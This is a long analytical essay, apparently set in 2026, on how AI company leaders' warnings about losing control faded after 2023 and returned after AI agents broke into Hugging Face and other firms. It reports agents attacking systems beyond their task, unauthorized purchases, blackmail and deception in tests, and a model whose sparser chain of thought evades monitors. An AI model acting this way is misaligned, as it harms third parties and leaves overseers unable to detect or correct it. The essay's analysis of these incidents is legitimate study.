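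OpenAI responds that alignment matters more than monitoring and that Astra's alignment has improved. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misaligned behavior by Astra and 73 by Sol. However, the monitor identified those cases by reading the chain of thought, and Astra's reveals less, so some of the improvement could come from poorer detection. More convincing evidence comes from tests in realistic office software, which don't depend on the chain of thought. Sol caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase, 19% of the time and Astra 3%. Those results give a business good reason to prefer Astra, but they are little evidence of how an agent capable enough to get around its monitors would behave.

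The fourth premise also depends on a company admitting when stronger safeguards are needed. Anthropic reworded some of its risk thresholds for the August report. The blogger expects any leading company to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects the company to act if a model looks obviously dangerous but hasn't crossed a threshold. The company would then be relying on its own judgment under commercial pressure instead of a rule set in advance, which is what the thresholds were supposed to avoid.

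### Amodei's forecast for 2027

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that rated the risk of misalignment "low". Four weeks later, on 12 September, its chief executive wrote that he worried about a swarm of AI agents that "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" in 6 to 12 months. The two statements are compatible because the report covers only present models, but together they imply that AI may go from "low" risk to a disaster on that scale with less than a year of progress.

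The break-in at Hugging Face is the part of the forecast that has happened. Amodei accepted that it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage.

Amodei extrapolates from the first swarm to a later one. He assumes the later swarm would be about as misaligned but far more capable, because he thinks progress has been drastically faster since about the summer. He then imagines it building a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

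The assumption about capability is well supported, because Astra is much better than Sol at hacking. The evidence on misalignment is mixed. OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra is less inclined to attack systems outside its task, while the UK institute's simulation suggests that it still has some inclination to do so. The weakest part of the argument is the step from one company's servers to the whole internet. A swarm would have to keep control of the machines while their owners tried to remove it, many of them using capable AI, and Hugging Face contained the swarm that attacked it.

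Even so, the forecast places the danger much closer to today's products. In January, Amodei had warned of a "powerful AI" that might still be years away. The system he feared in September would need only the flaws of the summer 2026 models and the skills of the 2027 models. A business that signed a one-year contract for an AI service on the day he published the essay would still be using it when the period he forecast ended. He also wrote of gaining time before models reach "critical" levels, though OpenAI had released a model at its own Critical level nine days earlier. He evidently meant something worse than OpenAI's threshold, but people who hear both companies use the word may well wonder whether models have already reached the level he warned about.

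Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, reported the essay on the day it appeared, so the forecast window runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027. In December 2026 it is too early to judge the forecast, and it may be hard to judge even afterwards. Amodei said that a swarm "could be capable" of the takeover, not that one would happen, so reaching September 2027 without a takeover would not prove him wrong. If companies slow down as he proposes, it might even mean that his plan worked. A fairer test would be whether agents in a sealed simulation can by then capture a large, well-defended network and hold it against people trying to take it back.

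Veiga found no consensus on how likely such scenarios are or how soon they might come, so there is no widely accepted estimate to compare with Amodei's. The columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, mentions his "tendency to exaggerate" and recalls his earlier warning of a "white-collar bloodbath", though she still calls the prospect alarming. She mainly objects that he keeps building the systems he warns about. If he agreed with his former researcher Jacob Coxon, she argues, he would halt Anthropic's most advanced research, especially on AI that creates its own successors. Only the first criticism bears on whether the forecast is true, since Amodei could be right about the swarm and still be wrong to keep building.

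## The fall in talk of losing control after 2023 and its return in 2026

In September 2026, Amodei warned that AI agents might take over the internet, reviving a kind of talk that many people associated with 2023. Sam Altman roughly fits the usual account of this talk, which is that company leaders warned loudly in 2023, went quiet as money and political favor arrived, and started again after the break-ins of 2026. Amodei fits it less well, and Hassabis and Musk hardly fit it at all.

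### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The center explains on the accompanying page, *Statement on AI Risk*, that it wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts and public figures took the most severe risks seriously. According to CIO Dive, a trade publication, the center acknowledged that such concerns were hard to voice while businesses were rushing to adopt AI and share prices were rising on AI announcements.

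Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who ran the three leading laboratories, all signed the statement. So did the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. CIO Dive found no signers from Amazon or its generative AI partner at the time, Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents would break into three years later. A post announcing the news, *Statement on AI Extinction*, listed executives from Microsoft and Google "but notably not Meta". So even at the height of the worry, only part of the industry was talking about extinction, and Amazon and Meta had no warnings to withdraw later.

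The statement also committed its signers to very little. Two months earlier, an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and Altman had not signed it. Fortune (2023) reported that he had criticized the letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and observed that the new statement had even less nuance but left out the pause. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* described the concern as "the dangers posed by future AI systems". A chief executive could therefore sign the statement in May and release a stronger model in June without contradicting it.

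### Altman before the Senate in 2023

Without a count of leaders' statements over time, the best evidence of a fall comes from comparing Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023 with his testimony there in May 2025.

The first hearing took place on 16 May 2023, two weeks before Altman signed the extinction statement. According to a rush transcript (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*), he asked for a new agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

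Altman said very little about AI escaping human control, even though he would soon sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted an earlier sentence of Altman's calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs, and added that GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time, was "a tool, not a creature".

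Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic, told the senators that he did not think Altman's worst fear was unemployment, and that Altman had never told them what it was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". Durbin and others quoted the second remark as a grave warning. But Altman did not say what would go wrong, and his words could describe a terrorist using a chatbot as well as an AI system that nobody could stop.

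Altman came closest to describing misaligned AI when Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, intentionally or not. He proposed safety tests, including one for whether a model can copy itself and escape "into the wild". Later, Senator Jon Ossoff asked which abilities should bring a model under the licensing rules. Altman suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or behavior and the ability to help create new biological agents, which is mainly a worry about misuse.

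The senators spent most of their time on elections, false information, jobs, copyright and privacy. Near the end, Altman called this focus on current risks appropriate, but said they should also discuss how to confront more capable systems. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) has a similar balance, with sections on privacy, children, accuracy, disinformation and cybersecurity. He did not mention extinction or loss of control in it, and came closest in a sentence about outside testers who had checked whether GPT-4 could carry out "certain autonomous actions".

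### Altman before the Senate in 2025

The Senate Commerce Committee called its hearing of 8 May 2025 "Winning the AI Race". Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, described the lawmakers as "largely friendly and deferential". Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be to follow the European Union and create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, saw a notable shift in posture from two years earlier.

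Altman did not mention his old proposal to license the most capable models, which is also a form of prior approval. Cruz's question was loaded, though, and Altman might have objected only to heavy-handed regulation. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether the industry could regulate itself, Altman said no, and that "some policy is good". He added that as he had learned more about how the world works, he had become more afraid that policy could go too far.

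Loss of control came up as a joke when Senator Tim Sheehy, alluding to the *Terminator* films, told the witnesses that he slept better knowing they were "behind the wheel". He then asked each of them to say in five words or less what the government should do to help win the race. In the first two-thirds of the hearing, Altman said nothing about AI systems acting against people's intentions, though he volunteered a different concern, that people were coming to rely on AI for emotional support.

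In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, a four-page written statement, Altman (2025) gave three consecutive sentences to safety. He also wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's time in office. In 2023 he had told senators that AGI might take a long time. He was saying less about the dangers of AGI while describing it as closer.

| Subject | Altman in May 2023 | Altman in May 2025 |
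|---|---|---|
| Government approval | Asked for licenses for the most capable models | "Disastrous" |
| Misaligned AI | A proposed test for models that copy themselves and escape | Nothing in the first two-thirds of the hearing |
| Misuse | Elections, disinformation, biological agents | Very little; mainly hidden back doors in foreign technology |
| Competition with China | One danger of badly made rules | A main theme |
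| Benefits | "Vastly outweigh" the risks of the tools on sale | Will outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude" |

These two Senate hearings are better evidence that Altman changed his mind about regulation, or at least what he said about it, than that he stopped warning about AI. People often cite them as proof that he stopped, but he said very little about misaligned AI at the first hearing and apparently nothing at the second, so the decline was small.

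### Who else went quiet

Outside the Senate, Altman's tone had begun to change earlier. In an interview shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." In a September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, he did not mention extinction, and the only downside he specified was disruption to the labor market. But two months after the 2025 hearing, he told bankers at the Federal Reserve that AI might take over the world by accident.

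Amodei changed his emphasis for a while. A year after he put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25%, he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on how good the future could be. He later said he wanted to give people "something inspiring to fight for", which he thought both enthusiasts and safety advocates had failed to do. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's leading examples of his warnings concerned jobs and bioweapons, so misaligned AI may have featured less in them for a time. It was back at the top of his list by January 2026.

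Hassabis and Musk were both still talking about extreme risks in 2025 and 2026, so they don't fit the pattern. They may have warned less often in some years, but neither changed his message as visibly as Altman did.

Governments changed at least as much as the company leaders did. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the pendulum had swung and that "AI opportunity, not AI risk" was driving many political decisions. A leader who repeated a 2023 warning in 2025 would have found far fewer officials eager to hear it.

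### Five explanations

People have offered several explanations for why the warnings faded. These explanations lead to different predictions about who would go quiet and what would bring the warnings back.

| Explanation | Who should go quiet, and when? | What should bring the warnings back? |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial interest | Leaders who are raising a lot of money, as they raise it | A way to warn without losing ground to rivals |
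| A changed government | Anyone who wants help from Washington, from January 2025 | A change of mood in Washington |
| A backlash against exaggerated warnings | Moderates who fear the "doomer" label, from about 2024 | Events that make a warning sound sober |
| Misuse is easier to show | Nobody, but speakers should switch from misaligned AI to misuse | Real harm by misaligned AI |
| Sincere reassurance | People who watch the models closely, while the models behave | Models that behave badly |

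The commercial explanation fits the timing of Altman's change. In 2023 he told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI, and his written testimony stressed that a nonprofit controlled the company and that investors' profits were capped. By May 2025 he was promoting Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centers, and explaining a new corporate structure that would let OpenAI raise the capital it needed. However, OpenAI had already taken billions from Microsoft before the 2023 hearing, and Musk, who also needed investors for xAI, kept saying that AI might kill everyone.

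The change of government is the best explanation for the Senate hearings. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by thezvi, quotes Peter Wildeford, who follows AI policy and whose main guess was that Altman was trying "to represent his business and fit in with the vibes". But the change of government can't explain how talk of losing control began to fall, because Altman made his reassuring remarks of November 2023 and September 2024 while Joe Biden was president.

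Amodei attributes the decline in talk of losing control to a backlash against the sensational voices of 2023 and 2024. His own essay on the benefits of AI fits this account, since he wrote it partly to answer his reputation as a doomer. But a backlash is hard to distinguish from a lobbying campaign. If the blogger thezvi is right that people with money at stake organized much of the hostility, commercial interest was partly responsible for the backlash.

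Leaders may also have talked more about misuse because they had more real examples of it. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies, and according to Veiga, the company thought a Chinese state-sponsored group was very likely responsible. Misaligned AI had caused no comparable incident, and the examples of it came from laboratory tests, such as one in which an AI blackmailed a fictional engineer. This could explain Amodei's choice of examples in 2025, but it does little to explain Altman's testimony at that year's hearing, where he hardly mentioned misuse either.

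Finally, some leaders may have become less worried. At the 2025 hearing Altman said OpenAI was "very proud of our safety record", and more than 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week without a catastrophe. But Altman had told the senators in 2023 that he wanted licenses for systems approaching AGI, not for the models of the day, so the safe use of those models should have done little to ease concerns about more advanced ones.

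### The charge that the warnings were marketing

Some critics think the warnings of 2023 were never sincere. AlgorithmWatch compares AI companies with cigarette makers, who responded to evidence of harm in the 1950s by asking for more research. In its account, AI executives improved on this method by directing attention to a harm that had not happened yet. Politicians in early 2023 were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. AlgorithmWatch argues that talk of extinction made those problems look small and made the companies look like the only people able to control what they had built.

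AlgorithmWatch's best evidence is the later conduct of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. She repeated the language of the extinction statement in a September 2023 speech, then praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States, and a few months later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. AlgorithmWatch doubts that executives met in secret to plan this and thinks they more likely saw that the story worked and kept telling it.

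Most leaders of the biggest technology companies, including Jeff Bezos, Jensen Huang and Satya Nadella, played the danger down. This is strong evidence against a conspiracy by Big Tech as a whole, but weaker evidence against a narrower charge about OpenAI and Anthropic, which were younger and had more to gain from seeming uniquely responsible. Marcus raised a version of this charge at the 2023 hearing when he warned of regulation so burdensome that only large companies could comply. Altman had just told the same senators that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and a few others, and not on small companies.

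The 2023 transcript doesn't fully support either side. Altman responded to a quotation about extinction by discussing jobs, which he would be unlikely to do if he were using extinction to distract the Senate from present harms. Yet he did direct the strictest rules at future models. When Senator Mazie Hirono raised fake images, he suggested labels for them and reserved the licensing scheme for systems on the way to AGI. AlgorithmWatch is right that such a proposal places little burden on a company in the short term. But this doesn't show that he disbelieved in the danger, because someone who expected AGI to be far more dangerous than GPT-4 would propose the same thing.

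### The return in September 2026

Company leaders' warnings returned after a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all acknowledged that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. The Chinese leader Xi Jinping also raised the issue, telling a conference in July that people needed to keep AI from evading human control, according to Veiga.

On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jakub Pachocki published *An Alien Mind*, with its warning against scaling at full speed.

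Two days after the essay, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, most recently on the team that carries out the first and largest stage of training. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) quotes him accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) gives recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI, as his main reason for leaving. He expected that AI systems could soon "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. According to PBS (2026), he thought the companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. Veiga reports that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at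 10%.

Coxon's warning is harder to dismiss as marketing than any chief executive's. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his equity would have vested and no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up the money shows that he meant what he said, but it isn't evidence that 10% is a good estimate. His announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day.

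In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI had begun helping to build the next generation of AI, which he thought was the main cause of the faster progress since the summer. He thought this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems, and that companies should pursue it very carefully, "if at all". The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents went after targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group.

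He also explained why he had not wanted to slow down before. He wrote that in 2023 the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" He thought the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. Altman had made a similar point to the Senate, saying he was not sure what the industry would do after a six-month pause.

People had already proposed uses for extra time in 2023. Marcus told the senators that he cared less about pausing research than about pausing releases to a hundred million people until outsiders had reviewed them. He also warned about AutoGPT, an early program that gave a language model access to the internet and the ability to write code. Researchers could have studied this crude agent, though it would probably have taught them much less than the agents of 2026. Amodei himself argues that pacing would allow society to deliberate about how to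 use AI. Society could have started doing so in 2023. His argument shows that a slowdown is more useful now than it would have been then, but not that a slowdown made little sense in 2023.

### What the return says about the fall

The explanations that depend on the models' behavior fit the evidence best. The warnings returned within weeks of detailed reports on the break-ins. In January 2026, Amodei had written that much more significant action might eventually be necessary, but that this would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". Eight months later, he judged that he had it. Because he published this condition in advance, it is less likely that he changed his view for convenience.

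In 2023, Altman told the Senate that he expected times when OpenAI would find something it did not understand and "need to take a pause", but that it had not reached that point. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, which is at least consistent with what he had said.

Leaders also seem to have switched from talking about misaligned AI to talking about misuse because of the evidence available. Once AI agents had broken into real companies unprompted, leaders had an example of misaligned AI with a named victim. They kept talking about misuse as well. In the same week as the essay, Anthropic reported that it had blocked people from using its models for cyberattacks and for research that could have led to biological weapons.

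The change of government explains the return in 2026 less well. Donald Trump was still president that September, and the day after Amodei's essay he downplayed the need for his administration to check AI development, though he accepted some regulation. Pachocki and Amodei gave their warnings without an invitation from the government. The political mood had shifted a little, and Veiga describes the administration as keener than before to reduce cybersecurity risks. But neither man was testifying, and the explanation was always strongest for testimony. A third Altman hearing, before senators who still wanted to win a race with China, would test it properly.

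Commercial interest remains a possible explanation, in a modified form. It would not easily explain a leader calling for a slowdown that he expected to put his company behind, but Amodei did not call for one. He committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators even if no other company did, but made limits on speed depend on agreement among companies and governments. He wrote that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This may be realistic, because a company that slows down alone might only lose market share. Even so, his investors could accept the warning in this form. Coxon, who had given up his stake, was harsher about the same companies, as one would expect if commercial interest shaped what leaders say. One resignation is weak evidence, though, because unusually alarmed people are also more likely to resign.

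The break-ins may also have made leaders less afraid of a backlash, because they could now sound sober by talking about servers and financial costs. Amodei's scenario involved a network of hijacked computers rather than human extinction, though columnists still called it doomsaying.

The marketing theory is difficult to test because its supporters can count almost any warning as an advertisement. But AlgorithmWatch's version claims that executives talk about imaginary future harm to avoid discussing real harm, and the return of talk about losing control in 2026 contradicts this. The September warnings started from a real attack. Amodei extended it into a speculative future, but he also drew attention to something his industry, including his own company, had already done.

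### Whether it will last

As of December 2026, it is too early to say whether the return will last. One reason to expect it to last is that the companies have made it harder for themselves to avoid the subject. OpenAI has published a standard for reporting misaligned behavior, and Anthropic has promised outside evaluators lasting access and the job of reporting incidents. Both should keep producing news about misaligned models, even if chief executives don't discuss them.

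The 2023 precedent suggests that the renewed talk of losing control may not last. Altman signed the extinction statement at the end of May 2023, and by November he was telling an interviewer that he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct. The same interval after Amodei's essay ends around the beginning of March 2027.

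## Which companies' leaders treat their own models as a possible danger

A chief executive can warn that AI agents might escape human control without suggesting that his own company could have built them. Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 makes it possible to compare leaders on this point, because within four days those at OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had all taken a public position on slowing down.

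This section covers leaders who say that their own company's models could escape control. Warnings about "AI" in general, the industry or a competitor's model don't count. A warning about the company's next model counts for less, because customers can keep buying the current one. A spokesperson's confirmation of a past break-in doesn't count, since the company may have confirmed it only because it could no longer deny it.

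### Amodei and the attack on Hugging Face

Amodei treats Anthropic's own models as a possible danger. Several examples of misbehavior in his January 2026 essay come from tests of the company's model, Claude. A summary by Komosion mentions blackmail, deception and a case in which Claude concluded that it "must be a bad person" and turned destructive. In a leaked prospectus for a share sale, Anthropic also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

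Amodei sounded different in November 2024, when an interviewer asked him for his current estimate of the chance of doom, in an exchange that Lovely collected. He replied that companies should measure risks as they came up, and that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down".

Others think Amodei has warned about his own models too often. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former AI chief, who recalled that in 2019 Amodei had called the language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release openly. LeCun wrote that he had made fun of the claim then and that everyone should do so now. OpenAI, where Amodei worked in 2019, held GPT-2 back mainly because people might misuse it to mass-produce fake text, and the model turned out to be harmless by later standards. In 2026, Amodei was writing about break-ins that models had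 already carried out.

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that every frontier company should "act as if OAI-HF had happened to them". OAI-HF is his abbreviation for the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

Amodei admits fault in this line by listing Anthropic among the companies with similar incidents, and he declines to treat the attack as a competitor's embarrassment. But he also spreads the blame, because asking every company to behave as though it were responsible makes no single company look especially responsible. OpenAI decided to run hacking models with weakened refusals and then failed to contain them. Anthropic and its outside tester left internet access open by mistake. Different people made those errors, but "across the industry" makes it sound as if no one in particular did.

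The instruction to act as if a company's models had broken into outside organizations is also odd for Anthropic, because its models had done so four times. For Anthropic, it can only mean treating a small accident as seriously as a large one.

Events soon supported him, though. Six days after the essay, Google confirmed that its own models had carried out break-ins, so the problem behind the Hugging Face attack was not limited to OpenAI.

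Anthropic competes with OpenAI for customers and could have gained by calling the attack OpenAI's failure, but it spread the blame instead. Amodei wants governments to make other frontier companies accept the outside evaluators that Anthropic has accepted, and that demand is much easier to defend if every company has the same problem. He may well believe that they all do and also find it convenient to say so.

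### Altman on OpenAI's agents

Sam Altman could least easily speak only about AI in general, since the agents were OpenAI's. He had begun to warn before Amodei's essay appeared. On 3 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Axios published an interview with him, *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (Allen, 2026), in which Allen wrote that some of the most powerful voices in AI expected more ominous behavior from AI within weeks or months. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Fortune released an interview about the risk AI poses to humanity, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026).

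Altman replied to Amodei within hours. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote on X. He called evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and said "we will do the same". *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) includes the full post, in which Altman also wrote that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks.

Three days later, Altman spoke at Dreamforce, a business technology conference in San Francisco. According to a *Guardian* report quoted on Slashdot, he called the attack by OpenAI's agents a "wake-up call" for the industry. He also said that the public was "right to be afraid" of AI because people might lose control of it and a small group of powerful companies might impose their views on the world. Constantin (2026), in *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says*, reports his view that a company's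 commitment to safety should not depend on what its rivals do. Amodei, by contrast, made limits on speed conditional on coordination.

On 28 September Altman's company, OpenAI, halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. *Tech CEOs meet Trump as AI slowdown calls intensify* (The News International, 2026) identifies the model as GPT-6.1 Astra. The next day Altman told CNBC, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model," according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, an Associated Press report by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026). The decision to hold back the model suggests that Altman considers his own company's models a possible danger, not only those of other companies.

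Altman made his most direct statement in early October, when he said that OpenAI would disclose more cases in which its models had acted without permission, though none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). He was talking about OpenAI's existing models, so he clearly treats his own models as a possible danger. But the statement was also partly reassuring, because he told people how severe the cases were before anyone outside OpenAI could check.

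Altman has also made statements that put less weight on this danger. In December 2024, a Fox News interviewer asked him what would happen if the tool decided to take over. He replied that people were already good at working with tools and institutions far more capable than any one person, given "a reasonably level playing field". His answer was about how much power AI's owners have rather than what the AI might do. A day or two before Altman promised new disclosures, Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'* that he had said people who want AI must accept some harm. A leader can believe that his models misbehave and still think the benefits are worth it, but listeners who are told to accept bad things may conclude that nobody in particular has to prevent them.

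He also still warns about AI in general terms. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* reports that he described two ways AI could go "really wrong", one of which involves people losing control of their future.

### Agreement from Musk and Hassabis

Elon Musk reposted Amodei's essay with the words "Dario is right", and later wrote that he had been "sounding the alarm on AI for a long time". *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), a roundup of replies, quotes both remarks. Neither remark mentions Grok, the model made by his company, xAI, and neither did his statement to a jury that spring that AI "could kill us all". Musk's warnings are among the most severe from any executive and are usually about AI as a whole.

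The best evidence that he includes Grok is his proposal, in an interview with the *Economist* that summer, that competitors should get a week or two to examine one another's new models. They "can highlight issues and have an incentive to keep the others honest", he said. Engineers from OpenAI and Anthropic would search Grok for faults before its release, which makes sense only if Grok might have faults that xAI would miss or keep quiet about. But the plan would also let xAI inspect its competitors' models, so he had reasons to like it unrelated to doubts about his own.

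Demis Hassabis also agreed with Amodei's essay, writing that the details needed work but "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment". He did not name Gemini in his reported replies.

The timing makes this more awkward for Hassabis than for Musk. Hassabis was still running Google DeepMind when Google learned that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, and he endorsed the essay a few days before the public found out. His replies do not show whether he knew. If he did, he could hardly have announced it in a post on X while Google's position was that it had no duty to disclose. But the essay he praised calls on every frontier company to act as if it had been responsible for an attack, and Google had not yet publicly reported the attacks its own model had carried out.

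Hassabis has proposed an industry-funded standards body to test frontier models in areas relevant to national security. As with Musk's plan, one can infer that he thinks his own company's models need outside testing. This inference is weaker evidence than a direct statement, because a leader might support a rule mainly for its effect on less careful companies.

### Microsoft's two answers

Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman, both of Microsoft, differ on where the danger lies. Nadella wrote that "the AI we build" is worth pursuing only if it benefits people and they can control it. Huamani reports that Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" to get alignment right and liked the idea of embedded evaluators. According to Slashdot's summary of a Business Insider report, he supported broader third-party testing in an internal memo and warned that companies must take the time to make AI safe.

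Whether Nadella treats Microsoft's own models as a possible danger depends on what he means by "we". If he means Microsoft, he is making a strong statement that one of its models might escape human control and that the company should then give it up. If he means people in general, almost nobody would disagree with him. He seems to mean people in general, because he went on to say that a handful of entities must not control the effort and that other countries and academics should take part. When he talked about runaway AI in 2023, he also did not specify whose AI it might be.

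Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, replied with an essay. He shares the aim of developing advanced AI safely but objects to presenting models as if they were human, and his main example is Claude, a competitor's product. He thinks this practice makes AI more dangerous, because a system smarter than all of humanity would be hard enough to control without it. His criticism may be right, and it would be unreasonable to expect him to ignore a fault because a rival committed it. By the test, though, he worries most about another company's model.

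On 14 September, Microsoft released a 37-page manual on how it develops its AI and how it wants the AI to behave, and asked the public for comments. Since Microsoft wrote down how its models should behave, it presumably accepts that they could behave differently.

### Zuckerberg, Huang and the market

Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that every laboratory has "a strong natural incentive" to align its models because "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", according to Kitson's *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (2026). He added that companies face "significant liability" if their models do harm. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) sums up his position as leaving each company to make its own technology safe. Ten days later, he accepted that a company might pause development over safety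 concerns but still opposed an industry-wide slowdown, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

Zuckerberg conceded a little when he wrote that each laboratory had the responsibility "to move at the pace required to train its models safely". He evidently thinks a laboratory could go too fast and train its models unsafely. Meta is one of those laboratories, yet his reported remarks do not mention Muse Spark 1.1, the Meta model that had broken into another company. Meta had confirmed that incident only six weeks earlier.

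He has held roughly the same view for a decade. In a 2016 interview that Lovely quotes, he called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and expected machines to go on serving people "unless we really mess something up". He said that people built planes first and worked on flight safety afterwards, and that someone who worried about safety first would never have built a plane.

The market does push in the direction Zuckerberg describes, since few businesses would keep an agent that makes unauthorized purchases. But customers are much better at noticing when an agent fails them than when it harms someone else on their behalf. Suppose a hotel owner asks an agent to improve the hotel's rating on a travel site, and the agent breaks into the site and deletes the bad reviews. The owner sees the rating rise and renews the subscription. Hugging Face was in the position of the travel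 site, since it had not asked OpenAI's agents to do anything. Liability helps because victims can sue, but a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

Jensen Huang was blunter, telling the audience at Dreamforce that AI companies should "run as fast as you can". He also said "we don't need any new laws, we don't need new regulations", because market forces were already at work. He advised companies with doubts about a product to release it only once they knew it was safe. The day before, on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, he had put a call from President Trump on speakerphone. Trump called the growing concern about AI a "hoax".

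Huang's advice would not have prevented the disputed incidents, because a company can lose control of a model during testing, however long it waits to sell it. The break-ins happened during tests, and one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an unreleased OpenAI model.

He had thought about the scenario by 2023, when an audience member asked him after a public interview about the risks of AI. He described a "doomsday" system that gets out of the computer, learns by itself and starts pressing buttons. He said that people should always be involved when an AI learns, but did not say who should enforce this. He was talking about software that his customers would build, and he sells them the chips. A slowdown would threaten those sales more directly than it would threaten the reputation of any Nvidia model.

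### The White House lunch

On 29 September, leaders from both camps had lunch with Trump. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* that Amodei, Musk, Huang, Zuckerberg, Nadella, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended. OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman, while Altman presented new products at the company's developer event.

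The executives' private discussion of Amodei's warnings is known only from unnamed people who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* reporters Amrith Ramkumar and Josh Dawsey. According to *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026), which summarizes their account, Huang and other technology leaders questioned Amodei about sounding the alarm in public, and he replied that it was important to be honest. The Next Web, which published the summary, had not verified the account.

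The summary names only Huang among the questioners, although people sometimes describe the exchange as Huang and Zuckerberg ganging up on Amodei. It mentions Zuckerberg separately, citing Politico, as someone who has largely dismissed talk of existential risk. He certainly disagreed with Amodei in public and may have joined in at the table, but this account has too little detail to establish that he did.

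The reported question was about whether Amodei should have said these things aloud. The *Journal*'s sources do not describe Huang disputing that the break-ins took place. Amodei appealed to honesty in his answer, which would have been strongest if he had applied it to Anthropic, since it is harder to be frank about one's own models than about AI in general.

Amodei told reporters that "the technology has very real risks" and that ways to address them were "still under discussion". He signed the accord that came out of the event, as did Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk, Pichai and Brockman, but he called it only "a start". The signers promised internal controls, an outside auditor to check that they work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Nadella and Bezos attended, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump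 AI accord*.

Zuckerberg drafted the pact. He had begun thinking about it the week before, at a state dinner for the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, according to a source in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). The pact fits what he had been arguing all month, because each company looks after its own models and none has to slow down for the others. But a company that hires an outsider to check its controls is admitting in writing that they might fail. Zuckerberg and Huang therefore signed a milder version of an admission they had not made about their own companies in the debate over Amodei's essay.

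### Chinese developers

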